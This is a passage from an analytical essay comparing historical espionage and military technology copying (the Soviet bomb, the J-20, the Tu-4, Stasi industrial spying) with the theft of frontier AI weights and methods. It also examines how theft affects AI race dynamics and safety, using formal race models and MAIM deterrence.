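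According to Ord's figures, an American uranium-235 bomb took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, while the plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to make several bombs. Plutonium avoided the work of enrichment, but it did not save uranium, at least at first, because a reactor needs a large stock before it can start. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that Soviet enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and that if they had worked sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler gun type. The stolen design probably helped the Soviets more with their failure to enrich uranium than with their shortage of ore.

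The Soviets solved the ore problem largely by searching for uranium. They found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on their first reactor, and then opened large mines in the Soviet zone there. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

### How much time the spies saved

In the best-known estimate, Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). That would mean the intelligence saved roughly two to three years. He based his estimate on the strength of Soviet physics, which also enabled the scientists to make good use of what they received. Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) likewise rejects Russian accounts that treat spies as the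 fathers of the Soviet bomb, and describes a large network of nuclear laboratories built up before the war. In 1941 two Soviet physicists had worked out for themselves that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

Ord gives one to two years as the usual range for the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom he cites, estimated two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Gordin leaves open whether the Soviets saved any time, given how laboriously they checked the material, but thinks they avoided a lot of uncertainty. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify the time saved, because the Soviets redid the work and because most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the fuel.

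The dates support Wellerstein's point about fuel. Fuchs described the implosion bomb in June 1945, but the first Soviet production reactor did not start until June 1948, and the test came 14 months later. Kurchatov had hoped to finish in 1947. For most of the time between the theft and the test, the Soviets had a design but no plutonium for it, so having the design early cannot have saved all of those years.

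Knowing which fuel to make was probably worth more, but the gain was less than the 29 months between March 1943 and August 1945. Kurchatov's project was still small during the war and had very little uranium, so it could not make full use of this knowledge.

Fuchs's warning that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb could have saved further time. The Soviets had no plutonium to measure, and the Smyth Report did not mention implosion. Without the warning, they might not have found the problem until after their first experimental reactor started in December 1946. The Americans needed about a year to develop implosion once they knew they had to. Soviet designers might have done the same while they waited for plutonium, or the work might have delayed the test. One to two years therefore seems a more defensible estimate of the time saved than zero or three, but it depends on how quickly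 the Soviets would have solved problems they never had to face.

The most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it would work, and no country needed spies to learn it. No government could be sure until the Americans tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later showed the rest of the world. A CIA history calls this certainty an "incalculable advantage". The agency's forecasters had expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, and the history faults them for basing their timetable on American experience and leaving out this certainty, published information, espionage and the help of German scientists. An analyst who predicted China's progress in AI from its chip supply alone would be making much the same mistake.

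### Atomic secrets and AI secrets compared

| Point of comparison | Atomic bombs in the 1940s | Frontier AI | Effect on AI's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a spy can carry away | A design, without the fuel | The weights, which are a finished product | More exposed |
| What the thief must supply | Mines, reactors and chemical plants | Chips and power | More exposed for small-scale use, less for use across an economy |
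| Checking the theft | Years of repeated experiments | A trial run for weights, an experiment for methods | More exposed |
| Who guards the secret | One government, with soldiers and secrecy laws | Several companies and their suppliers | More exposed |
| What moves insiders | Mostly ideology | Probably money, careers and nationalism | Unclear |
| How long the secret stays useful | Many years | Months for a model, longer for some methods | Less exposed |

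The greatest difference is how much work remains after the theft. The Soviets had to create an industry before they could turn Fuchs's description into a weapon. A state that stole a 2-terabyte model could run it on a dozen or so chips and find out on the first day whether it worked. It would not need a second spy to confirm the file, although it might still worry that the owner had planted a fake or hidden something harmful in the weights.

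Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison works for a state that wants to train its own models, but it omits model weights, which can be copied and sent abroad over a network as an atomic bomb could not. Chips also differ from uranium. Groves's uranium monopoly could not last because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, whereas a country cannot obtain advanced chips by prospecting. But a few companies sell chips in large numbers for ordinary business, and buyers can smuggle or rent them, while bomb fuel had no such market.

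Military guard was of limited advantage to the bomb project, because Hall and Fuchs were inside the laboratory. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy, contrasts the bomb scientists, who "toiled in monastic, state-imposed isolation", with today's private and open-source AI developers. Ord concludes that even a developer with security like that of Los Alamos would probably lose its key ideas between two months and two years after a breakthrough, and that secrets would be harder to keep in peacetime or in a company. He concedes that only the Soviets spied with such success, and that they had unusual advantages, including many sympathetic communists.

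Whether a secret leaks after two months or two years matters more for AI than it did for bombs. A two-year-old bomb design was still useful, and the Soviets successfully copied one that was four years old. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a developer using four-year-old methods would need 64 times as much compute (2^(48/8)) as one using current methods. A leak after two months could help a rival catch up, but after two years the rival would probably have read about the method or reinvented it.

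No foreign government now has the appeal to Western scientists that the Soviet Union had in the 1940s, so a state may find fewer volunteers like Fuchs. But it can offer other rewards, including money, and people in the AI industry routinely change jobs for higher pay. The penalties are also much lighter than those atomic spies faced. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953, while Linwei Ding, who took Google's AI secrets, was sentenced to a year less a day. Some people might also leak out of national loyalty, or because they believe software should be open. It is hard to say whether all this produces more spies than communism did, but background checks that look for political extremists would miss most of these spies.

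### Whether spying matters less if progress comes from scale

A 2021 study that compared atomic spying with AI concluded that how much spies could matter depends on what drives AI progress. If progress relies on a few abstract ideas, like the principle of implosion, spies could make an enormous difference, because ideas are easy to pass on. If it comes mainly from making models bigger with known techniques, a view called the scaling hypothesis, then rivals already know what to do and lack only the chips and money. The study argued that spies could still help with engineering but would struggle to convey research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Students usually learn this by working beside an experienced researcher.

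One reader objected that the study said little about AI's commercial uses, which set AI apart from the Manhattan Project. The study's author agreed that the difference was very important and cited A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked in the civilian nuclear industry in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Security there was fairly loose because the Dutch were not building weapons. Khan took home what he had learned and became a leading figure in Pakistan's weapons programme. AI companies may resemble his Dutch employers more than Los Alamos, since their staff work mainly on commercial products that also have military uses. Another reader doubted the study's claim that spying makes rivals more hostile, arguing that even allies spy on one another.

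The claim about scale rests on a premise that is only partly true, because better algorithms have also contributed a large share of the growth in effective compute. Effective compute has grown roughly fifteenfold a year, with a factor of five from more computing and a factor of three from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms account for log 3 ÷ log 15, or about 40 per cent, of the growth.

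Scale also creates engineering secrets. To train a larger model, a company needs more chips and has to make them work together for weeks without the run failing. Ding's files from Google included the software that turns thousands of chips into a single supercomputer. Such knowledge is useful because progress depends on size, but a thief needs skilled engineers and a great many chips to benefit from it.

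The opposite of the claim is probably true for model weights. The more a developer spends on computing to train a model, the more a thief can save by copying the weights. Larger models need more chips to run, but still far fewer than to train. The 2021 study followed the atomic case closely, so it concentrated on ideas and engineering. A spy in the 1940s could not carry off the output of Oak Ridge, which took tens of thousands of workers to produce, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run.

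## Why stolen designs often failed to close the gap

Soviet scientists turned a stolen bomb design into a working weapon in about four years, but later thefts of military technology have often helped much less. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China's stealth fighter still entered service twelve years after its American rival, with weaker engines.

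Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become so complex that anyone copying them needs factories, laboratories and experience that spies can't supply.

### Why complexity makes copying harder

Gilli and Gilli argue that a country that is behind benefits from copying a weapon only if it can build up the necessary industry fairly easily, and if the leader's know-how reaches it before the weapon becomes obsolete. Many scholars of international relations had instead assumed that copying was easy, following the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. He wrote that such a country has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can use what the leaders have already worked out, avoid their mistakes and spend the savings on improvements.

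Both have become harder. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 has 5.6 million. Faults often come from parts that don't work together, and *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A thousandfold increase in parts, from 300 to 300,000, raises the number of pairs about a millionfold, from 45,000 to 45 billion. In most pairs, the two parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

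Small errors also matter more. On a stealth aircraft, three screws sticking out less than an eighth of an inch can make the plane visible to radar. The Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. It solved this in the early 1980s by buying better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. A stolen design can therefore become useful later if somebody sells the missing equipment.

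Some of the know-how is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. An experienced engineer may see that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. In a large project, this knowledge is also spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one defector could bring only a fraction of what they knew.

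Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States tried to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, it had few records from the 1980s and almost all the experts had left. Gilli and Gilli report that the effort took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

### Germany's answer to the Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers that tried to match the best weapon of their day. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with turbine engines and a main armament of only big guns. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing fleet look out of date.

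Germany was badly placed to respond. It had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had opposed bigger ships and obstructed research on turbines because of the cost. The navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905.

Germany still caught up within three to five years. A 6-inch plate from the steelmaker Krupp was already about as effective as 8 inches of a British maker's steel, and Germany's chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. By 1910–11 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Gilli and Gilli calculate that 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Other counts put the Germans somewhat ahead.

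Spying contributed little to this, since the navy mostly ignored the intelligence it received. The case therefore shows how much a strong civilian industry could help a country imitate a rival in 1910, but it doesn't show that stolen designs were more useful then.

### China and the American stealth fighter

China had much more help. Besides the hacked files, it obtained wreckage of an F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999, recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies, and bought or licensed technology from Russia and Israel. It started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put the J-20 into service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22 became operational.

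Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior. Its sides and rear were easier to detect, and small extra wings near the nose increased its radar reflection from the front. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and engineers had reportedly not found the cause by 2018.

They also argue that copying saved China little time or money. China needed about twenty years to develop the J-20, as the United States did for the F-22. They estimate that a J-20 costs $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million, and describe this as a saving of 14 to 20 per cent. Those figures actually give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, though some of it may come from lower Chinese wages rather than theft.

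The stolen material may also have helped more than the comparison of development times suggests. In the 1990s, China's experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. If the J-20 then took China no longer than a comparable aircraft took the United States, which had already built two kinds of stealth aircraft, the stolen material may have saved China many years, though nobody knows how long the J-20 would have taken without it.

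### Objections to the argument

Gilli and Gilli had criticised scholars, including the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, for treating military hardware as easy to copy. Horowitz had warned that military technology could become "increasingly 'lootable'" as armed forces relied more on commercial products. His warning is directly relevant to AI, where the commercial product and the military asset may be the same file. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli's article in letters to the journal that had published it. The journal printed the letters with Gilli and Gilli's reply as Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019).

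Robert Farley, another political scientist, questioned the choice of cases. He pointed out that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). If so, Germany may have had an easier task because of the particular weapon it copied, rather than because weapons were generally less complex then. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

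Farley also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat that being second may be worth little when one side is hiding and the other is searching, because a tiny flaw can reveal an aircraft. They added that stealth had spread remarkably slowly, even though a Soviet physicist published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962 and American professors had been publishing technical insights since the 1980s.

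Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady in an interview that the most common objection to the article came from political scientists, who believed that a state with enough political will would find a way to close the gap. Engineers and defence managers, he said, had largely agreed with the article. He accepted another objection, that a state may not need to copy an expensive weapon if a cheap one can destroy it. A long-range anti-ship missile costs up to a little over $1 million, and the newest American aircraft carrier over $13 billion. But he noted that China was building carriers too.

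*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon*, a 2022 study by the American research organisation MITRE, gives copying more credit. It attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology, while agreeing that the most advanced technologies are hard to copy. Both positions can be true, because a military can copy most of its equipment and still be behind in the few weapons that matter most against the United States.

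### China's newer aircraft

The engine problem has lasted longer than China hoped. On 4 December 2026 the J-20A, an upgraded J-20, flew in a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show with engines from the older WS-10 family. It is unclear how many aircraft have the stronger WS-15, which a prototype reportedly flew with in 2023 (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). China may still be having trouble with the WS-15, or it may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. The WS-10 is a Chinese design, so the J-20 at least no longer depends on the Russian engines it used in its early years.

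In other respects China has moved quickly. Its J-20 fleet is growing fast. Another stealth fighter, the J-35A, entered service in mid-2025, and China is already upgrading its engines, sensors and weapons, according to El Español's *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio* (2026). China is also testing the J-36, a large tailless jet with no American counterpart in service. *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that footage from September showed engineers were still refining the jet's design.

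Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the US Air Force until January 2025, told Altman (*How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up*, 2026) that American aircraft were probably still ahead in survivability and sensing. He thought the new Chinese jets "may not be quite as good as ours" but that China might build more of them. Kendall said he had seen no intelligence for about two years, so this is an informed opinion based on public material.

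The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's university, describes stealth as a combination of engineering, mission planning and operational expertise. Chinese military writers tend to see it as a technical problem that better radar could solve, according to Defense News' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026). If the institute is right, blueprints would leave out much of what makes American stealth aircraft effective.

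The newer jets are consistent with Gilli and Gilli's argument. They wrote only that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, and by 2026 it had almost thirty years of its own experience with stealth. But their argument is difficult to test because it can explain a weak Chinese aircraft by the difficulty of copying and a strong one by China's experience. A better test would measure how much time the theft saved, which is very difficult for a single weapon.

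### The B-29 and the IBM computer

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber shows how well imitation could work in the 1940s. Three intact B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce the aircraft. His engineers took one apart, kept one for reference and flew the third. Hundreds of factories and institutes then made the parts.

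Even so, the Soviets had to adapt the design. American sheet metal came in thicknesses measured in fractions of an inch, which Soviet mills did not produce, so the engineers recalculated thicknesses throughout the aircraft to keep the weight down. They also used a Soviet engine and Soviet guns. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, less than five years after the B-29's first flight, and the Soviet Union built more than 800.

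The Soviets managed to copy the American B-29 bomber as the Tu-4 partly because they had real aircraft to measure and an aviation industry that had just supplied a world war. Soviet factories also learned to make new materials and electronics through the work. But the Tu-4 entered service in 1949, when jets were about to replace bombers of its kind. In 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets inflicted such losses on American B-29s over Korea that the Americans switched the bombers to night raids.

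The Soviet decision to copy IBM's computers was less successful. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a compatible family with its allies. The Soviet Union already had good designs of its own, including the BESM-6, a fast machine for scientists, and some leading Soviet computer engineers opposed the plan.

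The main argument for copying IBM's System/360 was its software. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another and had few programs, while a copy could run a huge library written for IBM's customers. But the first Soviet copies appeared only in 1972, two years after IBM announced the System/360's successor, the System/370. Many historians think the decision to copy prolonged the Soviet lag because it diverted engineers from original work and tied them to a design IBM was already replacing. Others blame poor Soviet chips and disk drives, which would have held back a domestic design too.

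### What East German industrial espionage achieved

East Germany spied on Western industry systematically and kept good enough records for economists to estimate the benefit. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. It lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while one at the embassy in Washington supplied 5,344.

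Stasi staff had described each item with keywords, which the economists used to match it to one or more of 16 industries. More than 100,000 items concerned computers and electronics. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, the part of its output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. In the formula

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity. Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the gap in *A* between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries that had received more stolen information. They controlled for each industry's initial gap and for each country's own research, measured by patent applications.

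More stolen information might have gone to industries that were about to improve anyway. To check for this, the economists looked at cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting, and found effects somewhat larger than in their main results. They also found that the information had no apparent effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which should not have benefited from it.

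Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 35 per cent would have fallen to about 30 per cent. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a 2017 draft, they estimated that a productivity gap of 189 per cent would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the spying, which would lower the ratio by only two or three per cent.

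A small share of high-quality items brought most of the gain, and industries already close to the West German level gained most. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that a copier needs its own skill to use what it steals. But spying also seems to have helped electronics, where East Germany stayed very far behind. The 2017 draft estimates that the gap there would have been 562 per cent without spying, instead of 416.

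Spying also tended to replace domestic research. Industries that received more stolen information did less open research and development of their own, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis considered the whole programme a failure, partly because the secrecy of spying conflicted with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson judge it more favourably because they count the productivity gains as well as the lost research.

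The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena was one of the Stasi's best customers. In November 1986 the company's director requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and several informants supplied material during 1988. The company presented its first chips that September, but they never reached mass production.

### Where AI falls

The complexity that Gilli and Gilli describe gives an AI developer almost no protection against someone who only wants to use its model, because a thief who copies the weights does not have to rebuild it. AI also needs less specialised equipment. A stealth fighter requires tools and materials that hardly anyone else uses, whereas AI models run on commercially available chips. In this respect AI is closer to the industry of 1914, when Rolls-Royce could go from making cars to making a successful aircraft engine within a year.

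However, the chips are among the most complex products in the world. A thief can avoid having to make them only while it can buy, rent or smuggle them. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* says China has spent more than a decade trying to acquire ASML's technology for printing the most advanced chips. It cites a December 2025 Reuters report that engineers in Shenzhen had assembled a prototype partly from older ASML machines. Reuters reported that the team included former ASML engineers and that the prototype had not yet produced working chips. This largely fits Gilli and Gilli's argument, since the project needed experienced people and real equipment and still took many years.

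Their argument also applies to building the next model, since much of what a developer learns from its experiments is tacit. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues more generally that foreign innovations are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge behind them. Gilli and Gilli also expected that states would need long trial and error to fit AI into their weapons, and a stolen general-purpose model would not remove that need.

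But China has far more skill in AI than it had in stealth aircraft in the 1990s. Its developers are only months behind American ones, and the East German results suggest that a thief this close to the frontier gains the most from each good piece of information. So tacit knowledge is probably a bigger obstacle for a state that has never trained a large model than for China.

Unlike a stolen aircraft, a stolen model may also supply some of the missing skill, because it can write code, explain methods and help run experiments. Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition, but their evidence predates today's coding agents.

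Spying might damage research less in China than it did in East Germany. East Germany's state enterprises could ask the Stasi for what they wanted and had little competition at home. Chinese AI companies compete with one another for customers, so a company that only copied would risk losing to one that also did research.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and rates each model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which mostly involve software.

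Suppose a thief steals a 27-hour model on the day it comes out and never improves it. After *t* months, its task length as a share of the leader's is

2^(−*t*/3.6)

| Months after the theft | Leader's task length | Stolen model's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 100% |
| 3.6 | 54 hours | 50% |
| 7.2 | 108 hours | 25% |
| 12 | 272 hours | 10% |
| 18 | 864 hours | 3% |

The speed of the theft matters less by comparison, since even a transfer that took 18.5 days would reduce the thief's task length as a share of the leader's by only about 11 per cent. A thief who stole the newest model every six months would never fall below 31 per cent of the leader's task length. One who stole a single model but could double its task length every six months would still have 57 per cent after 7.2 months. The calculation assumes that METR's trend continues, and a ratio of task lengths doesn't translate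 directly into military or economic power.

Copiers of earlier weapons and computers took much longer, but what they copied also stayed useful for longer.

| Original, and year it entered service | Copy or answer | Delay | Position of the original by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought, 1906 | First German ships of the type, 1909 | 3 years | In front-line service, with bigger ships on the way |
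| B-29, 1944 | Tu-4, 1949 | 5 years | Jets about to replace it |
| IBM System/360, 1965 | First Soviet-built versions, 1972 | 7 years | IBM already selling its successor |
| F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 years | Still among the best fighters in the world |

An aircraft design can last for decades because its owner can replace the engines, radar and software while keeping the airframe, as China is doing with the J-20. China could therefore spend twelve years catching up with the F-22 and still get a useful fighter. At the rate of progress METR reports, a twelve-month-old AI model could complete tasks only a tenth as long as the leading model could.

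Open-weight models further shorten the useful life of a stolen model. Raschka put the best of them about three months behind the frontier, so a model about as good as the stolen one might soon be free. The thief's advantage would last longer in cyber skills, where open-weight models lag further, or if the thief took a model before its release.

A stolen model does not get worse with time, however. Its age matters most in a direct contest with the leader, such as breaking into networks that the leader's newest models defend. A group that wants to attack a hospital that runs old software, or needs help with a weapon that others built long ago, could find the model just as useful a year later.

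## What exposure does to rivalry between states

Stealing AI weights or methods can change how two states treat each other, even if the thief's advantage lasts only a few months. A developer that sees its lead shrinking may skip safety tests, and a state that learns how advanced its rival's AI is may slow down, speed up or attack. No AI race between states has ended yet, so researchers study these reactions using simple mathematical models and evidence from earlier arms races.

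### How a smaller lead affects safety

In the best-known model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

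A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore prefers to race if

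*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader can afford safety of at most

*s* = Δ/*e*

with a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They explain that at this level, winning no longer makes up for the extra risk the second team would have to run.

With *e* = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If a theft halves the lead to 0.2, the leader has to cut that level to 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

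The theft also halves the thief's expected payoff, from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, because the leader becomes more likely to cause a disaster that hurts everyone. The thief would gain from an open theft only if it overtook the leader by more than 0.08.

A secret theft is more tempting. If the leader doesn't notice that its lead has shrunk to 0.2, it keeps its safety at 0.5. The thief can then win with a safety of just under 0.3, which triples its expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.3 and brings the chance of disaster to 70 per cent. In this model, any theft that the leader fails to prevent leaves it worse off, because it must take more risk if it finds out and loses to a thief that takes more risk if it doesn't.

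Theft does less harm between states that are not bitter rivals. At *e* = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) measures the lead in time, using a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that danger falls in the last three months. The developer can delay by at most 12 months, because a rival would catch up in that time. If a theft cut the rival's catch-up time to six months, the leader would have half as long for extra safety work. These numbers are forecasters' judgements, but the example shows why a few months could matter so much near the end of a race.

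### Whether rivals are safer knowing less

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about one another. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners. For two teams with *e* = 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
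|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 24% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues called it "surprising" that danger rises with knowledge. But a state can't keep its developers ignorant of their own work, so the last two columns are the useful comparison for a government deciding how much secrecy to impose.

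When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both teams know everything, close races are the danger. As μ rises, close races become rarer, but races between two weak teams become rarer still, so openness is more dangerous than secrecy at high μ. At low μ, openness can be safer if enmity is below its maximum. More competitors also make an open race more dangerous. With μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 59 to 79 per cent, which is a reason to worry about thefts that bring new states into the race.

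In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a team that is ahead by *d*, after subtracting the cost of its precautions, wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With *d* = 0.2, the team ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* = 1, 77 per cent if *m* = 6 and 98 per cent if *m* = 20.

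Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead usually determines the winner. In one of their simulations, public knowledge became the more dangerous case at a decisiveness of *m* = 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety brings little benefit, and a state that learns it is far behind may give up. The researchers note that their public case could describe a world in which spying has made secrets impossible to keep.

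It is hard to say which case fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology builds on an existing one and developers know how effort turns into results. Frontier AI partly fits that description, because developers can predict some of the benefit of adding compute. But a small lead has not yet let anyone win outright. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety for such a temporary advantage. The race could still become decisive if AI begins to speed up its own development.

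### Evidence from missiles, satellites and a hidden bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases, including the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that spy satellites disproved in 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that factories were producing missiles like sausages. He may have hoped that the United States would give up competing, but it rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better intelligence might have prevented some of this buildup.

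Yet the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, years after it had learned the truth. Ignorance can't explain that part of the build-up, so this case is weaker evidence for the benefits of spying than it first seems.

The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but the United States now hurried, failing with a launch in December and succeeding in January. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect openness to have the opposite effect when rivals are unequal.

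South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1990 without setting off an arms race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as an example of secrecy reducing danger. But the data centres behind frontier AI are much harder to hide than a small weapons programme in one country, and AI companies have to show customers what their products can do.

Secrecy can also leave the leading state without the confidence to be careful, because a state that can't see its rivals' progress doesn't know it is ahead and may assume, to be safe, that they are level with it. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A reader raised this objection to the 2021 study that compared atomic spying with AI. The author replied that a state could keep its techniques secret while letting others know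 roughly how capable its AI is. The reader then asked how anyone would ensure that such a disclosure was honest and credible.

Rivals can already learn part of what a country's AI can do by testing publicly released models. They can't test unreleased ones, which may matter most in the last months of a race. Spying could provide information that testing can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" (AI much cleverer than people). Washington would have less reason to rush if American intelligence could confirm this from inside Chinese companies, and more reason if it found the opposite.

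Models also differ on whether a smaller gap is always worse. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so theft could lead it to start taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an exception from this work, in which a larger gap is more dangerous than a small one when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may see recklessness as its only chance, and narrowing the gap could make it less reckless. For these high-enmity rivalries, which worry people most, the finding contradicts that of Armstrong and colleagues.

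### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that is losing a race can cut its own precautions or attack the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the possibility of such an attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, so major powers would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it succeed. If every state knows this, they argue, none should make an open bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment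 after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds.

The threats form an escalation ladder that runs from spying, including the theft of model weights, near the bottom, through covert sabotage of training and cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, to missile attacks at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what these steps mean, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and use AI to help inspect one another's projects.

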